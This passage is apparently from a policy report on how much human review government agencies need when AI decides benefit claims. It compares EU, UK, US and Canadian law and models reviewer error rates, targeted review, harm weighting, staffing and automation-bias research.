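Two EU laws apply to the rent claim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions made entirely by automated systems. The AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems even when a person approves their output.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone rent support clearly has such an effect. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A benefits agency will usually need a law that authorises the decision, because it has no contract with the claimant and someone who can't pay the rent has little freedom to refuse consent.

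The right to human review depends on the legal basis for the decision. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 itself entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If an agency relies on an authorising law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the claimant and the official both have to read it to find out what form human review takes. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information.

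In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU considered what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

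The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had the relevant information, or from the lender, which did not. The judgment treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

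The clearest parallel in government is an agency that buys or borrows a risk score from another body. If a benefits office nearly always refuses people with a high fraud score, the body that produced the score may have made an automated decision, even though an official at the office signs the letter. The judgment does not directly settle cases where one agency runs both steps. The same reasoning supports treating the draft refusal as the decision if the caseworker almost always follows it, but a court might reach that result more simply by finding that her involvement was not real.

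Regulators and lawyers have tried to define real human involvement. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those that are not inputs to the algorithm. The law firm DLA Piper calls for many of the same things as Wagner, including time and information, and adds that the reviewer must be independent. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither law adequately addresses the quality of human oversight or how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

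### European Union: the AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, even when a human approves each decision. A system is exempt if it doesn't materially influence the outcome, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or preparatory work, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. A tool that only copies figures from payslips into a form might qualify for the exemption, but it would be much harder to argue that a tool that assesses eligibility and drafts the refusal does.

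Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They don't have to approve every case, except in remote biometric identification, where in general at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. A supervisor who watches the rent decisions and can halt the run might therefore satisfy Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR could still bar the automatic refusals.

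Article 26 applies to the deployer, which in this example is the benefits agency. The agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the agency must tell them it is using high-risk AI. Other articles of the Act require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and give people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation.

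The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk rules, and the law firm Ropes & Gray gives the same date. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. An agency should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act rather than older commentary. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already on the market comply. None of these dates affects Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

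### United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". It is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant effect.

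The new articles generally permit an agency to take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the new rules are not retroactive. The safeguards require the agency to give the person affected information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the decision.

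Tighter limits still apply to decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership. These decisions require explicit consent or, for a public body, usually both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a substantial public interest. The rent system could easily fall under these limits, because payslips often show sick pay or union dues. An agency that wants to refuse claims automatically should either exclude these entries from the processing or establish that it meets the stricter conditions.

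Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined. Anyone deciding whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations stating that particular arrangements do or don't qualify. According to LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in UK public bodies, the review must be more than token and should be timely, meaningful and competent.

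The same Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The caseworker with 40 seconds would probably pass this test, since she could in theory refuse to sign. Parliament used different words for everyone else, which suggests that a benefits office must do more than give someone the opportunity to intervene.

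The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) recommends considering together what the decision is, whether it is significant and whether a person is meaningfully involved, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision will look for human involvement at the wrong point. In one example, a hospital triages patients using a system's predictions of how urgent their cases are, without meaningful human involvement. The ICO classes this as automated decision-making, even though doctors presumably treat the patients later.

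On that view, the Home Office's old defence that its visa tool only allocated applications would not be enough by itself. Sorting rent claims into clear and doubtful ones could be a significant decision if the doubtful ones take two months. Automatic approvals are also covered, because the general rule, unlike the separate rule for law enforcement, does not require the effect to be adverse. A claimant whom the system paid too little could therefore ask for a person to look at her case.

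Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions. The ICO's guidance is not yet final. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected a final version later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) says that regulations taking effect in May require the ICO to prepare that code.

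### One refusal under four sets of rules

Suppose the system mistakes the warehouse worker's monthly pay for weekly pay and refuses her claim, and a covered national agency runs the scheme in each place. In one version nobody approves the refusal. In another the caseworker signs within 40 seconds without seeing the payslip. In the last she has the payslip, five minutes and the authority to reject the draft. (In that version she would probably catch the mistake, but assume that she misses it.)

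| | Nobody approves | Caseworker signs in 40 seconds | Caseworker checks the payslip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** (M-25-21) | Allowed; high-impact, so the minimum practices apply | Same | Presumed high-impact; the agency might rebut this by adopting OPM's reasoning |
| **Canada** (Directive) | Allowed at Levels I and II only | Directive applies; doubtful at Levels III and IV | Directive applies; allowed at every level |
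| **EU** (GDPR) | Prohibited unless an exception applies, normally an authorising law with safeguards | Probably the same | Outside Article 22 |
| **EU** (AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply) | High-risk duties | Same | Same |
| **United Kingdom** (2025 Act) | Allowed with four safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data | Probably the same | Outside Articles 22A to 22D |

The American agency has the most freedom to remove the caseworker. If it keeps her but does not show her the payslip, it gains no legal advantage, because even under OPM's interpretation she is ratifying the output. The claimant should get a timely human review and an appeal if the agency considers them appropriate, and the agency may use its existing appeals process for this.

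In Canada, the agency must first determine the system's impact level. A score of 54% puts the system at Level III, where a person must make the final decision, but a score of 46% doesn't trigger that requirement. The 2023 text doesn't specify how carefully the person must review the case, so an agency could argue that a signature is enough, though the draft amendments would make that very hard to argue. Level III also entitles the claimant to a plain-language explanation of the denial, which might reveal to her that the system recorded four times her real income.

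The legal difference between a real reviewer and a nominal one is largest for the EU agency. Unless a law authorises its automated decisions, the agency is probably making prohibited ones when a caseworker signs off in 40 seconds, and more testing won't make them lawful. If the caseworker has the payslip and enough time, the refusal falls outside Article 22, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, including the rule that personal data must be accurate.

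The British agency can run the first two versions lawfully if the safeguards work and it deals with any sensitive data on the payslip. In those versions, the claimant can insist that a person look at her case. In the last version she loses that right because a person has already been meaningfully involved, but she keeps any appeal that benefits law gives her. LOTI and Shoosmiths point out that other law will often still require human review and transparency for decisions outside the special regime.

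The refusal letter may look the same in all three versions, so the claimant has to find out which version produced hers. M-25-21's minimum practices don't require an agency to tell an individual that AI was involved, so she would have to look for the system in the agency's public inventory. Canadian departments generally have to give notice before the decision, and European and British agencies must tell people about solely automated decisions. But an agency that wrongly counts the 40-second signature as human involvement won't think it owes her that notice, and she may never learn that she could have asked for a person.

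## Choosing the level of oversight

The law often lets an agency decide how much human attention its cases need above the legal minimum. For the same system, the agency can have a person approve every case, send only flagged cases to a reviewer, or let every case proceed without individual review and monitor the results.

More review is often safer, but reviewers miss errors and sometimes turn a correct output into a wrong one. An agency can spend well over a thousand hours on review and end up with more wrong decisions than it would have had without any.

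### Which way each factor points

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates factors that make an agent's errors more harmful, such as actions that are hard to reverse, from factors that make errors more likely, such as a complicated task. An agency also has to consider whether a human reviewer would help, which depends on the number of cases, the time available and how easily a person can spot an error.

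| Factor | Approve every case | Review flagged cases | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | A mistake can cost someone income, housing or liberty | Serious harm is possible, but only in cases the agency can recognise | A mistake is a nuisance |
| Reversibility | Nobody can fully undo the effect | Staff can undo it at some cost if they find it soon | Staff or the user can undo it in minutes |
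| Volume | Staff can give every case proper attention | Staff can give some cases proper attention | Staff could read only a tiny share |
| Speed | The decision can wait for a person | Most cases can't wait, but the doubtful ones can | Waiting does more harm than a mistake |
| AI error rate | High or unknown | Low overall, with most errors in certain kinds of case | So low that reviewers would add more errors than they remove |
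| Ease of seeing an error | The reviewer can compare the output with its source | A flag can direct the reviewer to the problem | Errors show only in totals and trends |

Reversibility depends on what happens to the claimant, not on whether staff can change a database record. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. A refusal letter is more like the email, because the agency can withdraw the letter but cannot always undo its effects.

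Speed can be a reason for or against review. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, point out that delays from review can do harm in an emergency. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers' time as a queue, in which checking one draft delays the rest. Below some level of risk, the delay from a check does more harm than the errors it would prevent. But a fast system can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it. If the rent system issues 600 decisions an hour and a supervisor takes 20 minutes to notice a fault, 200 decisions will have gone out by then. Monitoring is therefore a poor safeguard for a fast system with serious effects, unless the agency delays sending the letters.

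People overseeing AI can also overestimate how much they notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no obvious failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. But an agency can make errors easier to see. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. An AI assistant that cited its evidence raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24% to 34%.

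### How many errors review removes

Suppose an agency handles N cases and the AI gets a share e of them wrong. Reviewers catch and correct a share d of those errors. They also spoil a share f of the correct outputs, for example by misreading a payslip that the system had read properly. If reviewers check every case, then:

wrong outcomes = N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]

The first term, e(1 − d), is the share of cases in which reviewers miss an AI error. The second, (1 − e)f, is the share in which reviewers introduce a new error. Without review, the number of wrong outcomes is N × e.

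In this illustration, an agency has 10,000 cases, and its reviewers catch 60% of errors (d) and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs (f). Both d and f depend on how the agency sets up its review, so a real agency would have to measure them.

If the AI is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, it makes 500 errors. Reviewers catch 300 of these and miss 200. They also wrongly change 95 of the 9,500 correct outputs, which leaves 295 wrong outcomes. Review therefore reduces the number of errors by about two-fifths.

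If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, it makes 100 errors. Reviewers miss 40 of them and spoil 99 of the 9,900 correct outputs, leaving 139 wrong outcomes instead of 100. The reviewers are as good as before, but their review now adds errors because there are fewer to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

Reviewing every case reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if e is greater than f/(d + f). With these figures, the break-even error rate is about 1.6%. Nevada's contract for its appeals tool allows a much higher rate, one wrong ruling in ten. At that rate, review by its referees would reduce wrong outcomes unless they were much worse than these reviewers.

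An agency can also lower the break-even point by improving the review. Suppose a colleague must confirm any change a reviewer makes to a draft, and this halves f without reducing d. At an AI error rate of 1%, review would then leave about 90 wrong outcomes, slightly fewer than the 100 without review.

### Reviewing only the riskiest cases

Errors are rarely spread evenly. A claimant with one employer and a fixed salary is easier to assess than one with three part-time jobs. Suppose the agency can pick out the riskiest 20% of cases, and these contain 70% of the AI's errors. (This figure is illustrative too.)

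At an error rate of 5%, the 10,000 cases contain 500 errors, 350 of them in the 2,000 cases under review. Reviewers miss 140 of those 350 and wrongly change about 17 of the 1,650 correct outputs. With the 150 errors in the 8,000 unreviewed cases, that makes about 307 wrong outcomes. At ten minutes a case, the three options compare as follows.

| | Wrong outcomes if e = 5% | Wrong outcomes if e = 1% | Reviewer hours |
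|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Review the riskiest 20% | 307 | 77 | 333 |
| Review every case | 295 | 139 | 1,667 |

At the higher error rate, reviewing a fifth of the cases gives the agency 94% of the benefit of reviewing them all. Reviewing the other 8,000 cases would take another 1,333 hours and remove only about 12 more wrong outcomes, at about 116 hours each. At the lower error rate, targeted review still helps even though full review does harm, because the AI is wrong in 3.5% of the riskiest cases, which is above the break-even rate, but in fewer than 0.4% of the rest.

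These results depend heavily on the agency's ability to find the risky cases. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on financial questions that AI models answered wrongly but with confidence. Reviewing the 20% of answers that looked least certain from the models' output would have caught only 7% to 25% of these errors, compared with about 20% for a random selection. Choosing answers by signals from inside the models would have caught 26% to 40%, but an agency that buys a closed model may not have access to those signals. If the riskiest fifth of rent claims held only 25% of the errors, targeted review would leave about 444 wrong outcomes instead of 307.

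Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore need different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with human help, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An agency that chose between them on accuracy alone would pick the one that needed more staff. (A target of 76% would be far too low for refusing benefits.)

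*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates the review of cases in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefit costs, and they don't have enough staff to recheck every case before paying. They could use a statistical risk score to choose which cases to check, or have AI read each file and flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip.

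Combining risk scores with flags brought 26 of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the threshold below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Where risk scores alone and the combination both worked, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Part of this gap comes from Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while checking one part of a file without a flag takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The combination remained cheaper in most places when those assumptions changed, but nobody has yet shown that AI can flag SNAP errors this well. The simulation also leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce, so f is effectively zero.

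Flags also miss some errors. If a claimant never mentions a second job, nothing in her file will contradict her stated income, so the AI will have nothing to flag. In the simulation, such omissions were enough to keep Massachusetts above the threshold when it relied on flags alone. An agency that reviews only flagged cases should therefore check some unflagged ones too.

When there are more flagged cases than reviewers can handle, it isn't always best to start with those most likely to be wrong. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked cases by multiplying the chance of an error by its severity and by how easily someone could repair it, then dividing by the cost of review. They used a test set where half the answers were wrong and reviewers had time to check 20% of the answers. Ranking by risk alone left 88% of the wrong answers unrepaired, and the fuller ranking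 left 72%. The fuller ranking did better partly because it favoured easy repairs over severe errors, which would be a bad choice for a benefits office. A caseworker who can't repair a doubtful refusal can still hold it back and ask for more evidence, so the office should give severity more weight than ease of repair.

### Weighting errors by severity

So far, the calculation has given a wrongful refusal the same weight as an unnecessary request for another payslip. The agency can correct this by weighting each kind of error according to the harm it does.

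In the earlier case, the AI is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose each AI error is a wrongful refusal, with a weight of 10, and each correct output that reviewers spoil only delays a payment by a few days, with a weight of 1.

| e = 1% | AI errors left | Errors reviewers add | Unweighted total | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Review the riskiest 20% | 58 | 19 | 77 | 599 |
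| Review every case | 40 | 99 | 139 | 499 |

Reviewing every case led to the most errors of any option but the least harm. If the agency had counted errors without weighing them by harm, it would have removed a safeguard that protects claimants from the worst outcome.

With different weights, full review can do more harm than no review. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time but its errors are small overpayments, with a weight of 1, while suspicious reviewers sometimes refuse valid claims, with a weight of 10. Weighted harm is then 500 without review, 1,150 with full review and about 455 with targeted review.

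The weights are a policy judgement, which the accountable owner should make openly. HART's designers made such a judgement when they chose to overestimate risk more readily than underestimate it. The agency often doesn't need a precise number. In the table above, full review beats targeted review as long as an AI error is at least 4.5 times as bad as a reviewer's, so officials who can't agree whether a lost home is 10 or 50 times as bad as a short delay would still reach the same decision.

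*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also accounts for the cost of review. In its model, review is worthwhile when the AI's chance of error exceeds the error rate after review plus the ratio of the review's cost to the loss from an error. Ten minutes of review costs about $6.67 at the $40 an hour that Chohlas-Wood assumed. If 2% of reviewed cases are still wrong, review is worthwhile above an 8.7% chance of error when the loss is $100, and above 2.1% when the loss is $5,000. The cut-off should therefore differ between kinds of case.

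In this model, the threshold never falls below the 2% that reviewers themselves leave wrong, however large the loss. Even when someone could lose her home, more of the same review doesn't help if the AI is already more reliable than its reviewers. The agency needs to improve the review itself.

### Measuring the error rate on the agency's own cases

The right level of oversight can change if the error rate is 5% rather than 1%, so an agency needs a fairly accurate estimate of its own rate, which it can't get from a vendor's benchmark score.

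*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many objects are in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. The five best averaged 86% on this stricter test.

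Government work often requires this kind of consistency. Suppose the rent system reads each payslip correctly 97% of the time and a claim includes four payslips. If the errors are independent, the system misreads at least one payslip in about 11% of claims, although the vendor could truthfully advertise a 3% error rate.

Errors may also fall mostly on particular people. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. A rent system might likewise misread every payslip from an employer with an unusual layout. The overall error rate could be 1% while nearly all of that employer's staff get the wrong decision, so the agency should measure e separately for different kinds of case. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions, so a second AI system may be a weaker check than it appears.

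A model's settings also affect its error rate. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of answers wrong when set to reason at length and 5.1% when set to reason briefly, so an IT department that changed this setting to save money could more than double the number of errors. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, which is a concern for any agency that accepts photographs of documents.

None of these figures estimates e for a benefits office. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made models fail, so everyday cases could be easier, but a real claim file could also be longer and messier than a single question. The study gives a reason not to assume that f is zero. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had kept only those that at least three of four people could solve.

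To measure e, the agency can run the system on a random sample of its own recent cases, including bad scans and unusual jobs, and have experienced staff decide the same cases without seeing the system's answers. How many cases it needs depends on how rare the errors are. Chatrath and colleagues recommend choosing the oversight policy on one set of cases and testing it on another, because a policy can perform better on the cases used to select it than on new ones. The Government of Canada advises having experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand for comparison, which would also show whether the error rate has changed since launch.

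The agency should tell reviewers the system's error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI reviewer of financial statements checked more when the experimenters told it that the error rate was higher. Human reviewers who hear only that a system is "highly accurate" may check too little.

### When the factors conflict

Kandikatla and Radeljić match oversight to risk, with a human in the loop for high and medium risk and a human on the loop for low risk. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't settle cases where the risk is high enough to warrant human approval but another factor makes approval slow or useless.

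If a decision is both serious and urgent, the agency can let the system immediately take only the action that would do less harm if it were mistaken. A tenant who faces eviction tomorrow can't wait a week for a caseworker. The system could pay one month's rent at once, up to a limit, and leave the full assessment to a person. It should have no power to refuse an urgent claim by itself, because a tenant who is wrongly refused could lose her home, whereas a mistaken payment costs the agency some money.

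An approval step gives little protection against serious errors that reviewers can't see. The agency could give reviewers better evidence, such as tax records to compare with the payslips. If it can't, a person should make the decision from the start, without AI. The Government of Canada similarly advises departments to try AI in low-risk internal work and decision support before higher-impact uses that may include automation.

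The remaining conflict, between high stakes and too few staff, is the one that officials argue about most.

### The dispute over staffing

Rudolf Rojas, a US Department of Agriculture official, called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 and said "we just don't have the resources anymore", Will reported. He wanted vendors to improve the AI in their products and the country to develop more rules for AI. Ajay Phogat, a customs official, disagreed. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, and said that whoever does so is "still responsible for the consequences".

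Rojas and Phogat were partly talking about different things, Rojas about a shortage of people and Phogat about responsibility and the security threat from AI. An agency remains responsible whether or not it can afford reviewers, so Phogat's point is correct but doesn't solve the shortage. Rojas's conditions for letting agents run alone, such as minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, are also incomplete because they mostly protect networks and limit what an agent can reach. An agent that decides rent claims needs permission to refuse them, so it can misread a payslip and wrongly refuse a claim without exceeding its privileges.

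Similar worries have come up at the Department of Veterans Affairs. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that officials gave this assurance in July, while Democrats expressed concern about staffing levels. Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had reported incorrect information from claims-processing technology. If those reports are right, the department needs staff with enough time to notice such errors.

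The arithmetic supports Rojas on one point. If the rent agency receives 10,000 claims a month and each reviewer has 140 hours a month for cases, reviewing every claim for ten minutes takes about twelve full-time staff. An agency with only two or three reviewers can't do this properly. With 333 staff hours a month, it could spend only two minutes on each claim. If that reduced the share of errors caught from 60% to 20%, and reviewers still spoiled 1% of correct outputs, an AI error rate of 5% would leave the agency with 495 wrong outcomes a month, compared with 500 if it did no review at all. If the same staff spent ten minutes on each of the riskiest 2,000 claims instead, there would be 307 wrong outcomes.

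A lack of reviewers doesn't show that the AI is accurate enough to work without them. Rojas wanted the tools to do the work "and then report back to us", but somebody still has to read the reports, investigate the alerts and correct the mistakes. The Government of Canada expects departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need and how they will resource it, including how they will deal with tired reviewers. If an agency can't staff the review that its most serious decisions need, it should give the AI fewer of those decisions.

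### Layering oversight by stakes

Most agencies can vary the level of oversight within a system, automating the minor actions and saving their reviewers for the serious ones. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, did this for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

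An AI agent handled about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audited a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between systems, the agent proposed a solution and an engineer had to approve it. The agent didn't handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes. The case study doesn't report how often the agent was wrong, and password resets are very different from benefit claims, but governments can use the same method of matching oversight to the type of task. The method also allows for not using AI on some tasks, an option that discussions of oversight often omit.

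The rent agency could divide its 10,000 claims like this, again with illustrative numbers and ten minutes per review.

| Output | Main risk | Oversight | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 ordinary grants | Small overpayments or underpayments, which staff can usually correct | Monitoring and a monthly audit sample | None before payment |
| 500 grants that are unusually large or have conflicting documents | A debt the claimant can't repay | A caseworker reviews each one before payment | 83 |
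| 2,000 refusals | A lost home | A caseworker approves each one with the payslips on screen | 333 |
| Accusations of fraud | Prosecution or lasting damage to the claimant's record | A person investigates and decides; AI only gathers documents | Separate team |

The first three rows need about 417 reviewer hours, a quarter of the time for full review, and a caseworker still sees every refusal.

The agency should base the level of oversight on what the output does, not on how confident the AI is. A refusal should go to a caseworker even if the system rates it 99% certain, because a confidence score won't flag an error the system is confident about. The level should also depend on scale. One reminder letter is a minor action, but mistakenly sending it to 50,000 people could overwhelm the agency's phone lines, so a mass mailing needs approval even when a single letter doesn't.

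If an output fits two levels, the stricter one should apply. IMDA also recommends that systems take no action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. A refusal of a rent claim would therefore wait until an official approves it. Since waiting also hurts the claimant, the agency needs a deadline after which a more senior official takes over the case.

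A task can move to a lighter level of oversight once the agency has evidence from its own cases. If a year of audits shows that the 500 flagged grants are wrong no more often than ordinary ones, the flag isn't identifying risky claims. The agency could then use the 83 hours spent on them to review refusals, giving caseworkers another two and a half minutes per file.

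## Setting up human review that catches errors

Sending every refusal to a caseworker protects claimants only if the caseworker catches the mistaken ones. The calculations above assumed that reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors. Researchers have tested real reviewers in radiology, policing and child welfare, and the results depend heavily on who the reviewers are, what they can see and how their organisation sets up the work.

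### How well people catch AI errors

The worst results come from radiology. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (May 2023), reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

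| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied error rate on the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column combines the other two, assuming that both rates apply to the 40 later images. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. Only the most experienced radiologists had a lower error rate than the suggestions they were checking, and it was only slightly lower. The others accepted most of the wrong suggestions and departed from about a fifth of the right ones.

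These figures don't transfer directly to a benefits office. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a deployed tool. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, and the right ones may have helped the radiologists reach 80%. Few agencies would deploy a system that was wrong 30% of the time, but rarer errors could be harder to catch, because people become less vigilant when a system seldom fails.

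Wrong AI suggestions can also make people look less carefully. In another study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, mammogram readers' median cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. Similarly, a caseworker who sees that the AI has confidently recommended refusal might not open the payslip.

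Experience sometimes protects people from AI errors better than it did in the 2023 experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. This is only weak evidence because the study had so few readers.

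The best evidence that reviewers can resist a faulty system comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave the workers a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

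A fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers ordered an investigation in 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but in only 57% of the cases given that label by mistake.

The hotline workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that band. The hotline workers had apparently noticed real problems that the score didn't reflect.

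More than half of the wrongly labelled families still faced an investigation, although some may have needed one for other reasons. The research was also retrospective, so it can't prove why the workers did well. But the workers were professionals making real decisions about children, which a laboratory experiment can't fully reproduce.

Other research on public-sector decisions suggests that people don't simply defer to machines. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. In two further experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They followed it no more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the later experiment,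 though, they tended to accept predictions of low performance for teachers from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

Single experiments can mislead, so it helps to look at many together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations.

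People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The losses were in tasks where people chose between set options, as a caseworker does when granting or refusing a claim. Tasks that involved creating content showed a small gain, which could have been due to chance.

Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI alone. They used 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between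 experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office.

The average gain over people alone supports giving caseworkers AI, but it doesn't show that caseworkers improve on the AI's own decisions. To find that out, an agency has to compare reviewed cases with what the AI would have decided by itself. Human review may still be worth keeping even if it lowers average accuracy, because some errors do far more harm than others.

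Recent experiments show that generated text can help or hinder reviewers. In one, an assistant that cited its evidence made people reviewing default judgments faster and more accurate. In another, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that fluent, confident prose may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

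Approval requests from agents are less well understood. Mitchell and colleagues base their warning about approval fatigue on users' own accounts, early research on people who use coding agents, and decades of work on older automation. Experienced developers, for instance, trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Approval fatigue is therefore likely, but an agency would have to measure for itself how serious it is.

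### Why the results differ

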